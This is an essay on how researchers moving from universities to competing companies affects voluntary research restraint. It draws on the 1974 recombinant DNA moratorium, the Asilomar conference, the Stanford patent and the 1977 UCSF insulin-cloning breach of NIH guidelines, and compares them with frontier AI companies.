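# How the Move of Researchers from Universities to Competing Companies Affects Voluntary Restraint: Recombinant DNA and Machine Learning

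## How peer pressure restrains research, and what employment by a company changes

Voluntary restraint in research means that people who could do a piece of research or development choose to delay, limit or forgo it when no law compels them to. Its most formal version is a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a defined class of experiments or developments. The best-known attempt concerned recombinant DNA, which biologists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, usually so that a living cell will copy it. The technique, which dates from 1973, lets a bacterium carry a gene from a virus, a frog or a human and sometimes make the protein that the gene encodes. In 1974 a group of American biologists publicly asked colleagues to postpone some of the experiments because they feared that such bacteria might spread disease.

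Nearly all the people they were addressing worked in universities or publicly funded institutes. That began to change in 1976, when Genentech, the first company with recombinant DNA as its business, opened in California. Professors soon joined, advised or founded competing companies. Also in 1976, the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued the NIH guidelines, safety rules that at first bound only the recombinant DNA research it funded.

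Machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, has gone through a comparable shift since about 2012. Its most capable systems now come from frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Such a company trains a model on enormous quantities of data using many thousands of specialised chips, sells access to it, and starts work on a more capable one.

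Whether researchers continue to show restraint after moving from universities to companies depends on why they showed it before. In 1974, no statute required restraint in recombinant DNA research, and researchers who ignored it mainly risked losing the respect of their peers.

### Recognition in exchange for findings

The standard explanation of why that opinion matters comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He argued that a scientific finding belongs to the whole community and that its discoverer has no right to control its use. The discoverer can claim only recognition, roughly in proportion to what the finding adds to common knowledge. Researchers get this recognition only after they publish the finding and let others use it. Scientists quarrel bitterly over who discovered something first because credit for the discovery is about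 all they can claim as their own.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who developed the idea in the 1960s, summarized it this way: "The organization of science consists of an exchange of social recognition for information." Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, quotes him in the Scholarly Kitchen essay *The Stick and the Carrot* (2010) and adds that recognition has no monetary value by itself but can be converted into a job, a grant or an editorship. David Crotty, a trained scientist, replied with the example of an associate whose several excellent papers helped her win three large grants. The grants brought an offer from a competing university, which she used to negotiate a higher salary and a renovated laboratory at her own. A good reputation also attracts students. *The reward system of science* (2017), a later overview of Merton's theory, counts both material and symbolic rewards as recognition.

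Peer esteem, the good opinion of other researchers in the field, matters a great deal to academics. When someone breaks a norm, peers can impose a reputational sanction, which is the loss of that esteem and whatever depends on it. For example, a researcher may spend years building a reputation, but one exposed case of faked data can end their career, and the offence stays visible in the published record.

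Refraining from an experiment is different from not faking one, and none of Merton's norms requires scientists to leave a question alone. One of his examples shows scientists being criticized for holding back. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, was admired for his talent but met disapproval for keeping important discoveries to himself, because scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when nobody profits from it. A moratorium doesn't require anyone to hide a result, but it does require scientists to risk being second in a system that rewards being first. Its supporters therefore have to create a new norm and persuade the field to treat breaking it as an offence, which is roughly what the biologists of 1974 attempted.

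Merton's picture is also flattering. Summers, in *The Impact of Work Organizations on a Scientific Discipline*, a 1968 doctoral thesis, objected that it fits an eminent minority in basic research much better than the many scientists who teach or turn knowledge into products. Summers also suspected that its historical material over-represents exceptional moments and unusually articulate scientists. Merton's account describes what academic peers can do to one another more reliably than it describes how scientists ordinarily behave.

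### When a reputational sanction works

A reputational sanction succeeds under three conditions, which Merton did not set out but which follow from the mechanism. Peers must be able to see the breach. They must share the norm, since people who think an experiment harmless will not shun whoever does it. And they must control something the offender wants. If any of these conditions is missing, the prospect of disapproval gives researchers little reason to wait.

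Violations are unusually visible in university research, because a biologist gets no credit for a forbidden experiment without publishing it and thereby revealing the violation. Merton wrote that the scrutiny of fellow experts puts scientists under "rigorous policing", perhaps more than in any other activity. But he had in mind false results, which colleagues catch when they try to reproduce them. A reckless experiment may be reproducible. Colleagues can recognize it from the methods described in the paper, but the paper appears months later, when any accident has already happened. Peer pressure therefore has to work by deterring researchers beforehand, if it works at all.

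Academics also have strong control over one another, because they sit on appointment committees, review grant applications and referee papers. They have less control over someone who is near retirement or so eminent that offending a few colleagues makes no difference. Agreeing on the norm is probably the hardest part. Researchers with the most to gain from an experiment may sincerely believe its risks are small, and a field divided over the risks will not punish anyone consistently.

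### What a company job changes

A company can profit from a finding that it never publishes. It may keep a method secret and sell what the method produces, or hold back a paper until it has applied for a patent. Merton saw this conflict with open science in 1942. He noted that patents confer exclusive rights of use and often of non-use, and cited an American court decision that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public. A patent eventually discloses the invention, whereas a trade secret may stay secret for good. Because the reward no longer depends on prompt publication in either case, outsiders may not learn that a company has broken a moratorium until long afterwards. The company's own employees are now best placed to see a breach, but they also have the most to lose by objecting.

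When managers direct research, the researchers' own norms may not decide what gets done. Summers treated a working scientist as making two exchanges at once, giving information to the discipline in return for recognition and following the employer's instructions in return for whatever rewards it offers. A research university tends to promote people for work that their discipline admires, so the two exchanges mostly encourage the same behavior. In a company they can conflict. An employee may believe firmly in a moratorium but have no say in whether the company observes it, since a manager sets the work and can give it to someone else. That manager may never have belonged to the discipline, and has investors and customers to satisfy. Merton thought that incentives to evade the norms of science develop in roughly this situation, where scientists deal mainly with lay people who cannot judge their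 claims.

Salary and shares weaken peers' influence more directly. Other professors review a professor's grant applications, but no academic committee can cancel a company salary or take back shares. Shares probably matter more than salary, because their value rises with the company's success and an employee who holds them loses money if the company loses its lead by waiting. Davis argued in The Scholarly Kitchen that because academic rewards reach scientists indirectly, they protect against the temptations of direct payment, such as those facing a doctor who is paid for every test. He offered no data, and Crotty replied that scientists already do all sorts of things purely for money. It is still plausible that direct payment tempts scientists more than academic rewards do.

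Peers keep some leverage over researchers who join companies, because companies compete to hire researchers and many researchers still want the respect of their field. Summers surveyed 985 microbiologists by post and found that workplace conditions affected how much they published, partly by changing how much they wanted to take part in the discipline. Unexpectedly, that wish had a much larger effect than any separate effect of the workplace. The survey dates from the 1960s and measured publishing rather than restraint, so it supports only the modest claim that a change of employer does not by itself stop a scientist from caring what other scientists think.

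University researchers already had rivals who could gain from their delay. Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974), which drew on surveys of American scientists, reported that more than 60 per cent had at least once seen someone else publish a discovery before them, and that about a third worried about this in their current work. In a company, the loss is larger and affects more people. An academic who waits while a competitor goes ahead may lose credit for a discovery, whereas a company may lose a patent, a market and its next round of investment. Its employees may then lose their jobs, including those who had no opinion about the moratorium.

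### Three kinds of commercial involvement

The phrase "going into industry" covers situations in which peers have very different amounts of influence over a scientist. When a researcher resigns a university post to work for a company, the company supplies the pay, equipment and instructions, and the changes in secrecy, authority and reward apply in full.

Many early biotechnology entrepreneurs kept university positions while working with a company. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard molecular biologist, joined the founding scientific advisory board of the Swiss start-up Biogen in 1978 and only later became its chief executive. A professor who owns or advises a company still needs grants, students and the respect of colleagues. The university can also set conditions, and American universities have long allowed about one day a week for outside work. But the professor also gains if the company gets a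 result first, and may be able to move an experiment that is awkward on campus to the company's laboratory.

Researchers can also compete for commercial rewards without leaving the university. Stanford University applied for a patent on the recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, a few months after the public appeal for a moratorium, and obtained it in 1980. A department that hopes for royalties or industry funding has a reason to work quickly and disclose little.

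It is unclear how much such incentives matter. *For money or glory?* compared surveys of experimental biologists, mathematicians and physicists over about thirty years and found that secrecy had increased, particularly among the biologists. By 1998 only 13 per cent of the biologists felt safe discussing their current work with everyone doing similar research. Secrecy was most strongly associated with the fear of being beaten to a discovery. Patenting was associated with greater secrecy among mathematicians and physicists but not among experimental biologists, which suggests that commerce does not explain the whole change. But commerce may still have contributed, because if the prospect of money had made an entire field more competitive, researchers would have become more secretive whether or not they patented, and the survey would have recorded the effect as ordinary scientific competition.

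### Who has to agree

Two more terms help compare attempts at restraint. A necessary party is a person or organisation whose refusal alone would defeat the restraint. The unit of coordination is the kind of party that makes and keeps the agreement, whether a researcher, a laboratory, a company or a state.

Suppose the four bakeries in a town agree to close on Sundays. If one opens, it takes the others' customers and they soon open too, so the agreement needs all four bakeries, though not the petrol station that sells a few rolls. The agreement is between bakeries because their owners set the hours. The shop assistants have no part in it, whatever they think of Sunday closing.

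Even if every other laboratory observes a restraint, a single one can defeat it by causing the accident the others were trying to prevent. Who must take part therefore depends on the danger. If a bacterium might escape, everyone with the skill and materials to do the work must take part. A restraint on the most capable AI models needs only the companies or states that can afford to train one, and any that could catch up while the rest waited.

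### Rivalry against concentration

There are two opposing hypotheses about what happens to voluntary restraint when researchers move into competing companies.

One view is that companies weaken restraint by adding rivalry. A company that waits gives its competitors an advantage worth far more than priority on a paper, and academic peers can no longer do much to punish those who go ahead. Managers might sincerely agree that a pause would be wise and still refuse to pause alone. The most they may offer is a conditional commitment, a promise of restraint that holds only if rivals behave in a stated way. Each company then has to trust that the others are keeping their promises in private. Having only a few companies does little to solve this problem, on this view, because even two can race each other.

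The other hypothesis is that companies make restraint easier, because a few managers can bind thousands of people. A moratorium among academics needs the consent of every laboratory able to do the experiment, and professors are hard to command. A chief executive can stop a project by withdrawing its budget and equipment, and can dismiss anyone who carries on. If most of the capable researchers work for five companies, five decisions might stop work that would continue despite an appeal to thousands of individuals. Five companies can also monitor one another more easily than hundreds of laboratories can. Companies also need to stay on good terms with customers, insurers and governments, so outsiders can influence them without relying on peer esteem.

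These could both be partly true. Concentration reduces the number of parties who must agree, while rivalry gives each of them more to lose by agreeing, and which effect is stronger may well differ between biology and computing. Managers can also speed a project up as easily as halt it. The number of parties who must agree can grow, because researchers who dislike a pause can resign and start another company. This is easiest when the work needs little beyond skill and a modest laboratory, as much early recombinant DNA research did, and much harder when it needs a building full of chips.

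## The 1974 moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In 1971, three years before the moratorium, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, put off an experiment after a younger colleague telephoned to object. Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to see whether the virus could carry the genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy it. In June she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg on June 28 because he feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and spread cancer.

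Pollack was 31 and had no authority over Berg, who at first saw no real danger but began asking other scientists what they thought. That summer Berg lectured on the work at a course in Sicily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes an interview in which he recalled that about eighty people sat up until midnight drinking beer and arguing about the hazards. He also visited virologists at the NIH. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the NIH's director from 1975 to 1981, says that in the autumn Berg told his co-workers they would postpone putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria. All of this happened privately. Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a warning letter to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it, according to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022).

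Mertz had already decided to stop, partly because she thought society, not scientists, should choose whether to develop genetic engineering. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis, a junior Stanford professor, found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA, and she used it to make hybrids of SV40 and bacterial DNA. When she reported this at a meeting that August, someone asked whether she had put the hybrids into *E. coli*. She said she had destroyed them in an autoclave, a pressurized steam sterilizer.

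Berg's laboratory was well placed to take the next step first, but it lost the credit by waiting. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the historian Doogab Yi (2025) argues that the pause created an opening for Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco. They spliced together two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on, and in March 1973 got *E. coli* to reproduce the result. Later that year John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with them to clone frog DNA in bacteria. Berg learned of this only afterward, and he was upset. He still won a Nobel Prize in 1980, so holding back can't have harmed his standing much.

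### The letter of July 1974

Boyer described the plasmid work at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973. Two researchers in the audience asked the chairs to hold a discussion of the hazards, and the participants still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on April 17, 1974. Berg recalled the geneticist Norton Zinder saying at the meeting that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

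Their letter appeared in *Science* on July 26 with eleven signatures. The signers asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins not already found in such bacteria. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The signers also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975 to discuss the risks.

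The moratorium covered only some recombinant DNA experiments. The letter asked scientists who wanted to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, as Morrow had done with frog DNA, only to weigh the decision carefully. Three of the signers, Boyer, Davis and the Stanford biochemist David Hogness, had unpublished experiments of this kind with fruit fly DNA, which the letter did not oblige them to stop. This made the appeal easier to sign and follow.

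Seven of the eleven signers had attended the April meeting. The other four seem to have joined through a negotiation. According to Fredrickson, who draws on an earlier history by the journalist John Lear, Cohen had asked to join the committee and Berg had turned him down, saying that it would consist of cancer researchers. Cohen then discovered that nobody at the meeting was an expert on plasmids. He feared that the committee would restrict his field and spare its own, so he threatened to write a separate letter and asked Boyer to join him. Berg invited Cohen to sign, and eventually Boyer, Davis and Hogness too. Cohen and Boyer had developed the method everyone was copying, so a rival letter from them would probably have split the field before the moratorium began.

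### Who had to agree, and what a refuser risked

The moratorium needed the cooperation of every laboratory able to make a dangerous bacterium. The number of such laboratories was growing, because the method needed little more than a suitable plasmid and EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence, and biologists shared such materials freely. Boyer's laboratory had isolated EcoRI, and he told the geneticist Jane Gitschier that it had given Berg's laboratory "enough enzyme to last a lifetime", as she reports in *Wonderful Life*. By the time the letter appeared, nobody could have enforced a pause by withholding the enzyme. Coordination was between individual laboratories. All eleven signers worked at universities or research institutes, and most of them headed laboratories and could decide what their own groups would do.

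A scientist who refused to comply could lose the respect of colleagues and, conceivably, a grant. The two losses are hard to separate, because the NIH awarded grants largely on the judgment of other scientists.

The evidence for peer esteem is better in the American case. Berg gave way in 1971, when no funder had taken a position. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, responded to the 1974 letter with a sixteen-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop experiments he was already doing. He sent out hundreds of copies, so going back on the pledge would have embarrassed him in front of his colleagues.

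Funding clearly mattered in France, where the government's research agency used its grant reviews in the summer of 1974 to impose a moratorium like the one the Americans had proposed, leaving biologists who depended on it little choice. Fredrickson describes no comparable threat by the NIH during the American pause. The NIH used its influence openly on February 28, 1975, the day after the Asilomar conference ended, when its new advisory committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* credits the success of the later NIH guidelines to scientists' sense of professional obligation and to the agency's ability to withhold support. In the seven months before the interim rules, American scientists may have foreseen that the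 NIH would act, but they seem to have held back mainly out of obligation and concern for their reputations.

### Did everyone observe it?

Accounts of the moratorium often include the claim that scientists everywhere kept to it. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that it "was universally observed" despite widespread consternation. Berg (2004) used almost the same sentence in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine repeats the phrase. These sources are hardly independent. Berg and Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, organized the Asilomar conference together. They wrote twenty years later and gave no evidence for the claim, and nobody had inspected laboratories or collected declarations.

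There are still reasons to think that compliance was high. Fredrickson read the archives, interviewed eleven participants and reported no violation. The letter's critics also behaved as though the pause was real, since scientists who felt free to ignore it would have had less reason to campaign against it. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained in *Nature* about the letter's pompous tone, partly because a misprint there had made his own long-standing research appear to be banned. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but called at Asilomar for the moratorium to end.

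An episode just before the moratorium makes "universally" harder to accept. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had found hybrid viruses that worried him, and in 1971 he was reluctant to send them to other laboratories unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. At a meeting, Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, listed the ways he could force Lewis to share them. Lewis sent the samples the next month. The NIH later required outside investigators to sign a memorandum of understanding before receiving such viruses, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not keep to it. So in the same period, some scientists in a related line of research broke safety promises they had individually signed.

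Berg and his colleagues also could not monitor every laboratory. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the biologist Matthew Cobb (2025) points out that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons program and that the Soviet scientists who came to Asilomar were involved in it. Cobb does not accuse them of doing any of the deferred experiments, but the American organizers could not have known whether they had. The evidence shows little more than that there were no known violations. That is still an impressive result for a moratorium that lasted seven months and left most of the field open.

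### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists, roughly ninety of them American, met from February 24 to 27 at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast. Berg had chosen whom to invite. The participant list includes few people from industry: one scientist each from Merck, General Electric, G.D. Searle and the Italian drug company Lepetit, and two from the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology, which the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche supported. One of the Roche scientists, Aaron Shatkin, chaired the working group on animal viruses. Fredrickson observes that nobody attended as a representative of an organization. The Merck scientist could give his own opinion, but he wasn't there to commit Merck to anything, and the organizers don't seem to have thought this mattered.

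The participants had to replace the pause with rules for resuming work, and the rules were harder to agree on. Working groups proposed sorting experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the risk. Some precautions were physical, such as specially equipped laboratories. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, also promoted biological containment, in which researchers would use bacteria and viruses too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. Virologists, plasmid researchers and others each suspected that outsiders were about to restrict their specialty. When Watson demanded an end to the moratorium without the restrictions that the plasmid group wanted, Singer immediately stood up and asked him what had changed in six months.

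Fear of outside control, as well as this kind of peer pressure, seems to have influenced the outcome. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained what could happen to scientists if someone fell ill, and one of them suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their experiments. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. Cobb likewise argues that they accepted rules because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones. If so, many of them voted for restraint partly to keep control of their own research.

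On the last morning an overwhelming majority supported Brenner's proposal that work proceed with appropriate safeguards. Shortly before noon Berg called for a show of hands on the whole provisional statement, and observers counted only four or five against it. Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, all voted no. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording. People agreed less than the size of the majority implies. Anderson, who thought the conference had far too few people with experience of dangerous microbes, voted in favor because he had not had time to think the statement through. Watson and Lederberg already had Nobel Prizes, and they probably had less to fear from their colleagues' disapproval than anyone else in the room.

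### The patent

Stanford had begun seeking a patent on recombinant DNA before the conference. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported on the frog experiment and the prospect of using bacteria to produce insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, saw the article and approached Berg and Cohen about a patent. Both had reservations, but Reimers persuaded Cohen that universities should not leave the financial benefits of their research to private industry. On June 24, a month before *Science* published the letter he had signed, Cohen submitted an invention disclosure, the internal form that starts a patent application.

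The moratorium did not delay Stanford's patent application. American law gave the university one year from the first publication to apply, so it filed in November, while the moratorium was in effect. Filing required no new experiments and did not violate the moratorium. Reimers assured the NIH that Stanford would use the patent carefully to prevent misuse, but he conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint.

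Stanford's patent attorney asked the other scientists on the three relevant papers to sign statements that they were not inventors, and two refused. Morrow wrote to Cohen and Boyer in January 1975 asking why he was not an inventor of a method he had helped to establish, and how they could patent work that the NIH had mainly funded. He insisted that the patent must not restrain other researchers. Robert Helling, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, replied in February that even the narrowest list of inventors would have to include himself, Morrow, Davis and Mertz. Two people on that list had received no credit for the first cloning experiments, and one of them, Mertz, had stopped short of cloning because of the possible danger.

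On February 10, two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers told a Stanford administrator about a discussion with the university's biochemists. They were worried about how other scientists would judge Stanford's motives for seeking a patent while telling everyone else to "go slow". They considered, among other options, giving the invention to an outside body or abandoning the application. Stanford continued with the application, and its lawyer stated that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally.

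Cobb writes that Berg was "horrified" to discover the patent filing a few weeks before the conference. By Yi's account, Reimers had raised the idea of a patent with Berg the year before, so only the filing itself could have surprised him. Berg feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Cobb agrees that publicity would have done damage, because it would have made the attempt at self-regulation look like a way of getting rich. Some participants did hear about the patent. Helling asked Cohen about it at the conference, and according to Helling, Cohen refused to discuss it. But most of those who voted on February 27 probably didn't know that one of the institutions behind the moratorium had a financial interest in the technique.

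### Cohen and Boyer

Cohen and Boyer are useful to compare because they were equal partners in the same discovery. Both signed the letter and stood to be named as inventors on the patent, but they responded differently once there was money to be made.

Cohen tried hard to appear disinterested. Shortly before Asilomar he told Stanford's attorney that the university had initiated the patent and that he would gain nothing from it personally. He preferred that the money go to a nonprofit university rather than to businesses that had not paid for the research. He did not join Boyer's company and only advised another, Cetus, in Berkeley. Other scientists still questioned the patent publicly at a symposium in June 1976, and some accused him of trying to control DNA cloning. He answered that Stanford would require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Within days he wrote to Reimers that he would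 not object if the university dropped the whole thing.

Criticism from colleagues had led Cohen to offer to give up a valuable patent, but the decision belonged to Stanford, which went ahead anyway. Cohen also needed to be credible to politicians as well as scientists, because he was campaigning against laws to control recombinant DNA research. Yi suggests that a more direct commercial role would have compromised his credibility.

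Boyer had been thinking about making human hormones in bacteria as early as 1974, the year he signed the letter. In April 1976 he founded Genentech with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, even though he knew the same people as Cohen and could expect much the same criticism. His choice broke no rule, since the moratorium had ended and nobody had ever asked scientists to stay out of business. Two people are a tiny sample, and they may have had different temperaments. Still, the comparison suggests that colleagues' disapproval had more influence on scientists who wanted something only a good reputation could provide than on one who could get what he wanted elsewhere.

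### Berg's later doubts

In their 1995 article, Berg and Singer worried that close ties between universities and companies "challenge our ability to maintain the openness and trust" on which basic research depends. But they did not want to keep commerce out of biology, and they defended patents, arguing that companies might not invest without them.

By 2004 Berg doubted that a conference like Asilomar could settle disputes over embryonic stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified crops. Such issues, he wrote, were often "beset with economic self-interest" and increasingly with ethical and religious conflicts that were almost impossible to reconcile. He said much more about the ethical conflicts than about money. Scientists in 1975 had been arguing about whether a bacterium might make people ill, which later experiments could answer, but experiments could not determine the moral status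 of an embryo. He also thought that the public had trusted the scientists of 1975 because they raised the alarm themselves, even though this set back their own research, and settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form.

Berg's contrast between the two periods is slightly overstated, since his own university had applied for its patent three months before the conference. Economic self-interest was present in 1975, but few people knew about it and even fewer had built their careers around it. Nobody at Asilomar had to consider how the rules would affect a company built on recombinant DNA, because none existed yet.

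## The race to clone the insulin gene, 1976 to 1979

The NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976. Within a year, biologists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had broken them while trying to clone the gene for insulin. Diabetics at the time injected insulin from cows and pigs, which caused allergic reactions in some patients. Anyone who could get bacteria to make human insulin would have a valuable drug and a famous scientific result.

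Eli Lilly, a drug company that sold animal insulin, brought several interested teams together on May 24 and 25, 1976. According to *Genetically Engineered Human Insulin Created*, an account by the diabetes charity JDRF, the first speaker described a rat tumor that made huge amounts of insulin and could supply raw material for cloning. Several of the teams already planned to clone the human gene.

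Three groups were the main competitors. At UCSF, the laboratories of Howard Goodman and William Rutter, who chaired the biochemistry department, worked together. Walter Gilbert led a group at Harvard. Boyer, also at UCSF, was working for Genentech, which he and Swanson had founded in April 1976. By the middle of that year the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins had invested $100,000 in Genentech, and Yi reports that the money paid for insulin work in Boyer's university laboratory. All three groups therefore began their work at universities, although one was working for a company.

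### What the guidelines required

The guidelines graded laboratories by their physical precautions, from P1 to P4, the level used for the most dangerous germs. They also restricted vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into bacteria. Before anyone could use a new vector, the NIH's advisory committee had to approve it and then the director had to certify it. University scientists depended heavily on NIH grants, which required them to follow these rules, so restraint was less voluntary than it had been in 1974.

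In January 1977 the NIH had certified only two plasmids for work with mammalian DNA. Rutter later testified that his colleagues had delayed their experiments while they waited for a better plasmid. They wanted pBR322, which postdoctoral researchers Francisco Bolivar and Raymond Rodriguez had designed in Boyer's laboratory. It made bacteria carrying a foreign gene much easier to identify, and its designers expected it to spread between bacteria less easily than other plasmids.

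### The breach at UCSF

Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US national bioethics commission, gives the fullest account. The NIH committee met from January 15 to 17, 1977, and provisionally approved pBR322 pending more safety data. Boyer, in Miami for a conference, telephoned the news to Rodriguez. Rodriguez then telephoned Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's laboratory who had arrived from Germany six months earlier. Ullrich told Rutter that he had heard pBR322 was approved and intended to use it, and Rutter agreed without checking. Ullrich later said he hadn't known that approval and certification were different. Peter Seeburg, another postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

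At a laboratory meeting on February 4, Ullrich and others learned that the director had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones after that, according to the university's biosafety committee, but they grew the ones they had and examined them for the insulin gene. The committee could find "no satisfactory explanation" for this.

On March 1 Goodman was at a conference in Utah, where William Gartland of the NIH told him plainly that the plasmid pBR322 was not certified for use. The next day Ullrich confirmed that one of his clones, made in pBR322, contained the rat insulin gene. It was the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

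Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of the NIH, in the middle of March. Rutter later testified that they agreed the laboratory would destroy the clones and nobody would make a formal disclosure. Cook-Deegan says that Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19. A few days later, Rutter and Goodman sent each other registered letters in which they gave the date as March 5, which is hard to reconcile with Rutter's testimony that he and Stetten decided to destroy the clones. They also wrote that they were keeping the purified DNA, since any danger lay in the living bacteria. At a trial in the 1990s, both men testified that they had destroyed the DNA too, but the judge did not believe them.

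The NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on April 18. Rutter submitted a paper to *Science* on May 9 reporting that the group had cloned the rat insulin gene in pMB9, and he and Goodman announced the result at a press conference on May 23. They didn't mention the earlier clones. The NIH certified pBR322 on July 7, after tests showed it was safer than the alternatives. Cook-Deegan concludes that the forbidden experiments were less hazardous than the permitted ones that replaced them.

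### February 4 or March 1

Accounts give different dates for the scientists' discovery of their mistake because researchers in the laboratory learned of the problem on February 4, while the laboratory's director heard it directly from an NIH official on March 1. Yi follows the university's own report of January 1978 and gives the February date. Cook-Deegan begins his paper with March 1 but later writes that Ullrich had known since the February meeting.

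Using only the later date makes the scientists look much better. In that version, Ullrich did nearly all the work in good faith, and the laboratory destroyed the clones within three weeks of learning about the problem. The earlier date means that people kept studying clones they knew they should not have for almost a month. They may have thought certification was a formality that would arrive any day, and pBR322 did turn out to be safe, but the guidelines left it to the NIH to judge its safety.

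### How it became public

The *Science* paper did not expose the breach, because it named pMB9, the certified plasmid. Readers had no reason for suspicion, except perhaps that the group had apparently repeated in three weeks work that had previously taken about six.

The news spread through gossip within the university. David Martin, who chaired the biosafety committee, heard rumors in May from a technician in Rutter's laboratory. He raised the matter at a committee meeting on June 3, but the members didn't learn enough to recognize a violation. The story became garbled outside the university. Yi describes a reporter telephoning Boyer and asking him to confirm that UCSF scientists had accidentally created a virus that nobody could kill.

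Nicholas Wade, a reporter at *Science*, called Gartland on September 9 and published the story on September 30, about six months after the clones were destroyed. Other newspapers and magazines then covered it. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were questioning how the group had worked so fast under the strict rules, and that a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments.

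Biologists had a strong reason to keep quiet in the spring. Congress was considering bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and they were trying to persuade it that they could govern themselves. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach in March might have led to a stricter law. If so, colleagues who reported Goodman's laboratory would have risked bringing tighter controls on themselves. It isn't clear that Stetten was thinking of this when he agreed to an informal resolution. But scientists can't be relied on to expose a colleague's violation when they will face tighter controls as a result.

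### What penalty followed

Senators questioned Rutter at a hearing in November 1977. UCSF and the NIH both investigated and took "no further action". Nobody seems to have lost a job or a grant.

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School fared worse, although he had not broken the safety rules. He had helped to write the guidelines but openly called the dangers imaginary. Soon after the UCSF story appeared, an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. The NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated, then cleared him. The missing document had been delayed somewhere between Harvard and the NIH. Everyone interviewed from his laboratory agreed that he had followed the rules, even though he despised them.

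The UCSF scientists faced much closer scrutiny when money was at stake. In 1990 the University of California sued Eli Lilly for infringing its insulin patents, and Lilly argued that the university had obtained one of them dishonestly. Gilbert, Lilly's expert witness, compared Ullrich's notebooks with the *Science* paper and testified that the published DNA sequences came from the pBR322 clones. Gilbert was not neutral, since he had competed with the UCSF scientists, but Ullrich and the university's own expert both conceded that one of the matches he found was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

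In 1995 the trial judge accepted Gilbert's analysis. He found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after February 4 and that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate, and he ruled that the university could not enforce the patent. An appeals court reversed this ruling two years later in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (Lourie, 1997). The university still lost the case because the appeals court agreed that the relevant claims were invalid. They covered the human gene, but the application contained only the sequence of the rat gene.

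### How Genentech avoided the strictest containment

Goodman and Gilbert planned to get the human gene from human tissue. Cells copy an active gene into messenger RNA, a related molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein. A biologist can extract this RNA, copy it back into DNA and put the copies into bacteria. The extract contains RNA from many genes, and in the 1970s nobody could rule out that it also contained fragments of a virus. The NIH guidelines therefore required a P4 laboratory for cloning human insulin DNA in this way.

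Boyer chose to build the gene from chemicals. Insulin consists of two chains, one of 21 amino acids and the other of 30. Biologists knew the order of the amino acids in each chain and which groups of three DNA letters specify each amino acid, so they could write down a DNA sequence that would make bacteria produce the chains. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, experts in synthetic DNA at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to assemble the DNA. It would contain only the letters the chemists put there, so it could not carry an unknown virus and did not need P4 containment.

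The team tried the method on a smaller hormone, somatostatin, and announced in December 1977 that bacteria had made it. They succeeded with human insulin the following summer, and Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech.

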